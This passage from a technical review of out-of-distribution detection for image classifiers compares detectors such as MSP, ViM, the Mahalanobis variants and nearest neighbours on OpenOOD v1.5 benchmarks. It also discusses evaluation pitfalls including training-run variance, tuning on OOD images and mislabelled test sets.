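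Lower classifier accuracy is another likely reason that detection gets worse with more classes. In Morteza and Li's experiments on real images, every detector did worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with their simulations. But the classifier's test error was also higher on CIFAR-100, at 24.04% compared with 5.16%. At the threshold for FPR95, a detector can reject only 5% of ID images. That is enough, in principle, to reject nearly all the misclassified images on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the detector has to accept at least 79% of them. Because misclassified images often have low scores, the threshold on CIFAR-100 must be low enough to admit many OOD images too.

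In Huang and Li's other experiments, detection changed considerably while the class ratio stayed at 1:999. They trained only the final layer of five pretrained networks of increasing size and found that larger networks generally had better accuracy and detection. When they trained more layers of one network, accuracy rose again, but detection sometimes got worse. They suspect that this extra training fits the labels too closely and makes the network overconfident on OOD images. Accuracy is therefore not an adequate proxy for all the other differences that affect detection.

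A cleaner test of the class ratio could use CIFAR-100's 20 broader categories. Training one network on the 100 fine labels and another on the 20 broad ones would change the ratio from 1:99 to 1:19 without changing the images. The networks would still differ in accuracy, but a researcher could match their accuracies by stopping the 20-class network's training early.

### When additional classes might help

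The evidence so far concerns additional classes that the detector must accept as ID. If the features stay fixed, these classes make density-based detection harder. For a nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed k, adding training images of new classes can shorten an OOD image's distance to its k-th neighbour but never lengthen it. ID images of the old classes already have close neighbours, so their distances change little. The gap between OOD and ID distances therefore narrows.

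But training a network on more classes also changes its features, which could have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of feature collapse, classes A and B differ only in x₁, so the network can discard x₂ and give the unfamiliar input (2, 10) exactly the features of class A. If the training set also has a third class, centred at (0, 5), the network needs x₂ to classify some of the training inputs. With x₂ among the features, a density estimate can detect that (2, 10) is far from all three classes. Similarly, a network that has to distinguish many species of butterfly is more likely to keep the wing markings that separate a Viceroy from a Monarch.

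More classes also give class-based detectors more directions to use. The relative Mahalanobis distance, for example, can use 99 directions with 100 classes but only 9 with 10. If OOD images differ from ID images in a direction that those 9 don't cover, the additional directions may cover it.

Some results fit this idea without establishing it. Ren and colleagues found that the plain Mahalanobis distance separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 much better on a pretrained and fine-tuned ViT-B/16 than on a Wide ResNet trained from scratch, although both classifiers had 100 classes. The ViT's pretraining included many more classes, but also many more images, and its architecture is different. Huang and Li's low FPR95 for 50 classes may also reflect a benefit from features trained to separate 1,000 classes, but they didn't compare it with features trained on the 50 alone.

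To measure the benefit directly, a researcher could pretrain several copies of one network on different numbers of classes, keeping the total number of images the same, and use the same 50 classes as ID for each copy. The pretraining classes would have to exclude anything shown in the OOD test images, because objects the network had already learned to recognise would not be new to it.

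## The detectors compared on the same models

The earlier sections compared detectors a few at a time, often on different networks. OpenOOD v1.5 provides fixed networks and image sets, so most of the detectors can go into one table. This section first explains ViM in more detail because it combines the logits with the geometry of the features.

### ViM: an extra logit for leftover features

Wang and colleagues proposed ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, in 2022. It adds a logit for an imaginary class that means "none of the others". ViM first finds the D principal components of the training features with the most variance. For a new image, it takes the residual, which is the part of z that these components can't reproduce, and multiplies its length by a constant κ:

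ℓ₀ = κ‖z_res‖

The constant brings the extra logit to the same scale as the class logits. A softmax over all C + 1 logits then gives the imaginary class the probability

p₀ = exp(ℓ₀) / (exp(ℓ₀) + Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ))

and a high p₀ marks the image as OOD. For class logits of 4, 1 and 0, an extra logit of 2 gives p₀ = 0.11 and an extra logit of 6 gives 0.87.

Since p₀ depends only on the difference between ℓ₀ and the energy score, ViM ranks images by

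log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ) − κ‖z_res‖

This is the energy score minus a penalty for features outside the main subspace. The penalty weights all residual directions equally, whereas the Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary little. Kim and Yoon tried values of 64, 128 and 256 for D, and 256 worked best on their validation images for every ImageNet network. For a ResNet-50, that leaves 1,792 of the 2,048 dimensions in the residual.

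### The results side by side

The table gives AUROCs in percent. Zhang and colleagues produced the 2023 figures, and Granz and colleagues added WeiPer in 2024. Kim and Yoon ran all the detectors in the 2026 rows themselves. Their near and far figures here are simple averages of the results they published for each image set. The CIFAR columns are for ResNet-18 networks, and the last four columns are for ImageNet-1k classifiers.

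| Detector | Year | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ResNet-50 near | ResNet-50 far | ViT-B/16 near | ViT-B/16 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2023 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 73.5 | 86.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 2023 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 77.0 | 86.4 | 80.1 | 92.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2023 | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 71.1 | 90.2 | 74.1 | 90.8 |
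| ViM | 2023 | 88.7 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 72.1 | 92.7 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| WeiPer | 2024 | 90.5 | 93.1 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 80.1 | 95.5 | 75.0 | 90.3 |
| MSP | 2026 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 80.4 | 77.9 | 76.1 | 85.3 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 2026 | 86.5 | 88.9 | 59.7 | 70.4 | 54.9 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 92.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2026 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 69.1 | 88.0 | 74.4 | 90.1 |
| ViM | 2026 | 88.1 | 91.0 | 74.3 | 81.6 | 71.8 | 92.6 | 77.0 | 92.7 |
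| Mahalanobis++ | 2026 | 88.7 | 91.9 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 74.7 | 95.3 | 79.9 | 93.3 |
| MahaVar | 2026 | 89.2 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 85.7 | 76.6 | 96.0 | 80.3 | 93.5 |

MM++ is missing because Hossain and colleagues trained their classifiers on ImageNet-LT and used different near-OOD sets.

MSP has no settings, so its scores are a good check on whether the older and newer rows are comparable. Its AUROCs agree to within about 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 and both ImageNet networks, but not on CIFAR-10. With MNIST as the OOD set, Kim and Yoon report 97.5% for MSP, whereas the three OpenOOD networks averaged 92.6% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which is too small for any of the three to have scored 97.5%. Either the networks or the image processing must have differed, so on CIFAR-10 it is safer to compare only rows from the same source.

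The nearest-neighbour rows also differ because Kim and Yoon stored a random 1% of the training images for every dataset. That is about 12 images per class on ImageNet-1k but only five on CIFAR-100, where the far-OOD AUROC is four points lower than in 2023. MahaVar's lead over nearest neighbours on CIFAR-100 is therefore smaller than it appears in the 2026 rows.

FPR95 is harder to compare because the older rows of the next table use OOD images as the positives and the 2026 rows use ID images. On the ResNet-50, MSP has almost the same near-OOD AUROC in both sets of rows, but its FPR95 is 65.7% under one convention and 80.2% under the other.

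| Detector | Year | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ResNet-50 near | ResNet-50 far | ViT-B/16 near | ViT-B/16 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2023 | 48.2 | 31.7 | 54.8 | 58.7 | 65.7 | 51.5 | 81.9 | 51.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 2023 | 38.9 | 25.4 | 55.5 | 52.8 | 65.0 | 40.9 | 65.4 | 28.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2023 | 34.0 | 24.3 | 61.2 | 53.7 | 70.9 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 31.9 |
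| ViM | 2023 | 44.8 | 25.1 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 71.4 | 24.7 | 73.7 | 29.2 |
| WeiPer | 2024 | 34.1 | 23.7 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 61.4 | 22.1 | 73.0 | 38.2 |
| MSP | 2026 | 59.8 | 47.1 | 76.7 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 60.1 | 79.0 | 56.4 |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 2026 | 64.0 | 67.7 | 94.8 | 88.6 | 96.2 | 75.7 | 66.7 | 36.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2026 | 52.1 | 42.6 | 79.5 | 78.3 | 84.3 | 46.1 | 83.4 | 56.8 |
| ViM | 2026 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 84.7 | 74.5 | 84.2 | 40.1 | 70.6 | 37.2 |
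| Mahalanobis++ | 2026 | 54.8 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 66.3 | 76.8 | 24.0 | 66.5 | 37.2 |
| MahaVar | 2026 | 50.3 | 43.2 | 76.9 | 63.6 | 73.7 | 19.6 | 65.9 | 36.8 |

### Which detector leads depends on the network

No detector has the highest AUROC in every column. Zhang and colleagues came to the same conclusion after testing nearly 40 methods.

On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours and WeiPer lead for near-OOD images and ViM leads for far-OOD images. COMBOOD, which Rajasekaran and colleagues tested on the same ResNet-18 networks, would lead both columns, with 91.1% for near-OOD and 94.6% for far-OOD. On CIFAR-100, WeiPer is the only detector in the table that clearly beats MSP on near-OOD images, and its score there relies mostly on an averaged form of MSP. Estimating density in feature space has so far added nothing to softmax for these images. It helps a great deal for far-OOD images on the same networks,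 where MahaVar beats MSP by almost eight points.

The performance of the plain Mahalanobis distance changes most between the two ImageNet networks. Its near-OOD AUROC is 21 points below that of MSP on the ResNet-50 and five points above it on the ViT-B/16. On the ViT, all four detectors of the Mahalanobis family beat every other detector in the table on near-OOD images. WeiPer ranks first on the ResNet-50 but is barely above MSP on the ViT. The refinements to the Mahalanobis distance matter most where the original Gaussian model fails. Normalizing the features adds 20 points to the plain distance's near-OOD AUROC on the ResNet-50 and only one on the ViT.

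SCALE, which doesn't estimate density, does better than all of these on the ResNet-50. It multiplies each image's features by a factor that depends on how the image's activation is distributed, and then computes the energy score. In Kim and Yoon's runs it scored 81.3% for near-OOD images and 96.5% for far-OOD images. On the ViT-B/16, however, it scored 59.1% and 75.0%, far below MSP. MahaVar and Mahalanobis++ do reasonably well on both networks, which matters more than a small lead on one if a developer has no OOD images to test with.

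Kim and Yoon found no difference in speed between MahaVar and Mahalanobis++, and both need much less storage than WeiPer or nearest neighbours.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD rankings

Granz and colleagues gave each detector one score for the near results and one for the far results. They divided the detector's AUROC on each benchmark by the best AUROC any detector achieved there, then averaged these ratios over the three ID sets, with the two ImageNet networks together counting for one third. A detector with the best AUROC on every benchmark would score 1.

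| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| WeiPer | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.984 | 0.959 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| MSP | 0.963 | 0.920 |
| ViM | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 0.829 | 0.877 |

NAC, a 2023 detector that builds histograms from activations and gradients, has the highest far-OOD value, 0.999. The comparison includes no near-OOD results for it.

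ViM ranks below MSP on near-OOD images but first in this table on far-OOD images. This is probably because textures and digits produce features outside the main subspace, while a near-OOD photograph mostly combines patterns that the main components already capture. For such photographs, the residual would add noise to the energy score. This explanation is incomplete, though, because ViM also beats MSP on near-OOD images when the network is a ViT-B/16.

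The averages also hide large differences between image sets. In the 2026 runs on the ResNet-50, nearest neighbours beat MSP by an average of 2.7 points on far-OOD images, but only because they lead by 14 points on Textures. They do worse than MSP on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. MahaVar and MSP have almost the same average on near-OOD images, but MahaVar is 4.5 points better on NINCO and 3.4 points worse on SSB-hard. The results on individual sets are more useful to a developer who expects a particular kind of OOD image.

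Even on a single set, AUROC and FPR95 can give conflicting results. With CIFAR-10 as ID and MNIST as OOD, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 86.6% and an FPR95 of 98.4%. This happens when nearly all the digits score just above the least typical ID images. If every digit scored higher than exactly 13% of ID images, the AUROC would be 87% and the FPR95 would be 100%.

### Gaps between detectors and gaps between training runs

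OpenOOD provides three CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, each trained separately. Granz and colleagues report the mean AUROC and standard deviation across the three, which shows how much the results vary between training runs.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 92.96 ± 0.14 |
| WeiPer | 90.54 ± 0.29 | 93.12 ± 0.34 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 ± 0.28 | 92.20 ± 0.21 |
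| ViM | 88.68 ± 0.28 | 93.48 ± 0.24 |
| MSP | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 84.20 ± 2.40 | 89.72 ± 1.36 |

Nearest neighbours lead WeiPer by 0.10 points on near-OOD images, which is less than either standard deviation, so a fourth network could easily reverse their order. The 0.84-point gap between nearest neighbours and the relative Mahalanobis distance is more convincing. The plain Mahalanobis distance varies about ten times as much as the others on near-OOD images, so its performance depends heavily on chance in training.

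MSP, nearest neighbours and the relative distance are effectively tied for near-OOD images on CIFAR-100, differing by at most 0.12 points, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15.

The other gaps are harder to judge. OpenOOD uses only one network for each ImageNet architecture, so its results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. WeiPer's figures are medians over ten random draws of its directions, but those draws reflect only the detector's own randomness. Kim and Yoon give no spread for MahaVar either. Its lead of 0.06 near-OOD points over Mahalanobis++ on CIFAR-100 is too small to be meaningful, but its far-OOD lead of 1.5 points might be real. Because both detectors run on the same network, the best test would be to train several networks, compare the two detectors on each, and count how often MahaVar scores higher.

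Changes to the training recipe matter much more than the random seed, as Müller and Hein's results for two augreg ViTs show. We therefore can't conclude much about ViTs in general from a table with one ViT-B/16.

### Tuning on OOD images

Researchers chose the settings for WeiPer, MahaVar, ViM and nearest neighbours using OOD validation images. MSP and the plain, relative and normalized Mahalanobis distances have no such settings, which puts them at a disadvantage in the table.

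OpenOOD keeps the validation classes out of the test sets, but the validation and test images come from the same collections. For both CIFAR sets, Zhang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes and used the rest of Tiny ImageNet as a near-OOD test set. For ImageNet-1k, they held out 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, which is also a far-OOD test set. Tuning a detector on the held-out images therefore uses some information about the style of the test images that a developer would rarely have.

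MahaVar's results on CIFAR-10 show how tuning a detector on one outlier dataset can make it worse on another. Kim and Yoon tried 26 values for its weight α and kept the one with the best AUROC on the Tiny ImageNet validation images. MahaVar's AUROC was then 1.0 point higher than that of Mahalanobis++ on the Tiny ImageNet test images, the same on CIFAR-100, and 5.1 points lower on SVHN, where it accepted 84% of the house-number images, compared with 60% for Mahalanobis++. Results on MNIST and Places365 improved by two to three points, so the tuning helped on average, but Kim and Yoon could not have predicted the loss on SVHN from the validation images.

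There is no sign of this on ImageNet-1k. With the ResNet-50, MahaVar gained 0.5 points on OpenImage-O, the source of the validation images, but 2.4 points on SSB-hard.

Without suitable OOD images for tuning, only the untuned detectors are realistic options. Among these, on CIFAR-100 and the two ImageNet networks, the relative Mahalanobis distance has the best or practically tied-for-best near-OOD AUROC, and Mahalanobis++ has the best far-OOD AUROC. In Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 models, Mahalanobis++ performs better on near-OOD images as well. I would give their result more weight because it covers many more networks.

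### Mislabelled and easy test images

*In or Out?*, the 2023 paper that introduced NINCO, found serious problems in most of the OOD sets then used for ImageNet. In some, more than half of the images showed objects from ImageNet classes.

A short calculation shows how much damage this does. Suppose that a share s of the supposed OOD images are really ID and get the same range of scores as other ID images. If a detector's true AUROC is A, the test will give

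(1 − s)A + s/2

With s = 0.5, a detector with a true AUROC of 95% appears to have 72.5%, and a perfect one appears to have 75%. The measured gap between any two detectors is half the true gap. Contamination could reverse a ranking if one detector tends to flag ID objects in unusual surroundings, since those false alarms would count as successes.

OpenOOD v1.5 avoids the worst of this by using NINCO and removing overlapping images from the CIFAR tests. Its ImageNet-1k test still has the opposite error. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that about 1.3% of the ID images show none of the 1,000 classes. By the same reasoning, a perfect detector would get an AUROC of about 99.3%. These mislabeled images matter when AUROCs approach 100%, but they should affect similar detectors about equally.

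Easy test images cause a different problem, because good detectors score about the same on them. On the ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ and MahaVar both have an AUROC of 98.4% on Textures, so this set can't show which is better. To avoid this, Galil and colleagues sorted possible OOD classes by how hard they are for each classifier, then built test sets at several levels of difficulty. Every classifier gets a suitably hard test this way, but two classifiers may be tested on different images. OpenOOD's near and far groups are much coarser, but they are the same for every network.

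### Unusual features and unfamiliar images

In *Position* (2025), Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that feature-based detectors mistake a large distance in feature space for being OOD, and that logit-based detectors mistake high uncertainty for the same thing. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes, and these can look ordinary for an OOD image or unusual for an in-distribution one. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier may produce ordinary cat features for an airplane and very unusual features for a cat in a strange pose.

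Better density estimation can't correct the first kind of error. If a share s of OOD images produce features with exactly the same distribution as ID images, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − s/2, even if the detector uses the exact densities of both. A contaminated test set has the same limit, and only looking at the images can reveal which is the cause.

The best near-OOD AUROCs on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k are all close to 80%, which would be the limit if 40% of near-OOD images had ordinary features (s = 0.4). Partial overlap between ID and OOD features could also produce these results, as could weak detectors. A more direct test is to train a second classifier on the features of labelled ID and OOD images. If it separates new images from the same sources with an AUROC far above 80%, the features contain evidence that the density detectors miss. If it does no better than the detectors, the features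 are probably the problem.

Li and colleagues also considered several remedies: combining features with logits, as ViM does; using larger models and more data; representing epistemic uncertainty; and outlier exposure (training on OOD images). They concluded that none of these removes the mismatch between what the classifier learns and what OOD detection requires. They also found that generative models have their own fundamental limitations.

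The best defense of feature-based detection starts with the definition of OOD. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as OOD, roughly, if nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has practically none. On this view, low density is the right signal, and photographs of airplanes clearly qualify as OOD for a classifier of cats and dogs. The mistake comes from measuring density after the network has discarded information needed to tell such images from ID ones. Better features can reduce that loss. In the tables, switching from the ResNet-50 to the ViT-B/16 raises the plain Mahalanobis distance's near-OOD AUROC by 24 points with no change to the detector, which suggests how much the features matter.

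Some errors would also remain with any method. The definition covers each image together with its label, and a new class's label never occurs in the ID data, so every new class is OOD even if its images look identical to those of a known class. No detector could tell such images apart, whether it used a classifier's features or the raw pixels. These errors therefore aren't evidence against supervised features in particular.

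Defenders can also reply that unusual features can be useful evidence of an unfamiliar image, even if the two aren't the same thing. This reply is stronger for far-OOD images than for near-OOD ones. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, MahaVar on the ResNet-50 accepts 20% of far-OOD images and 74% of near-OOD images.
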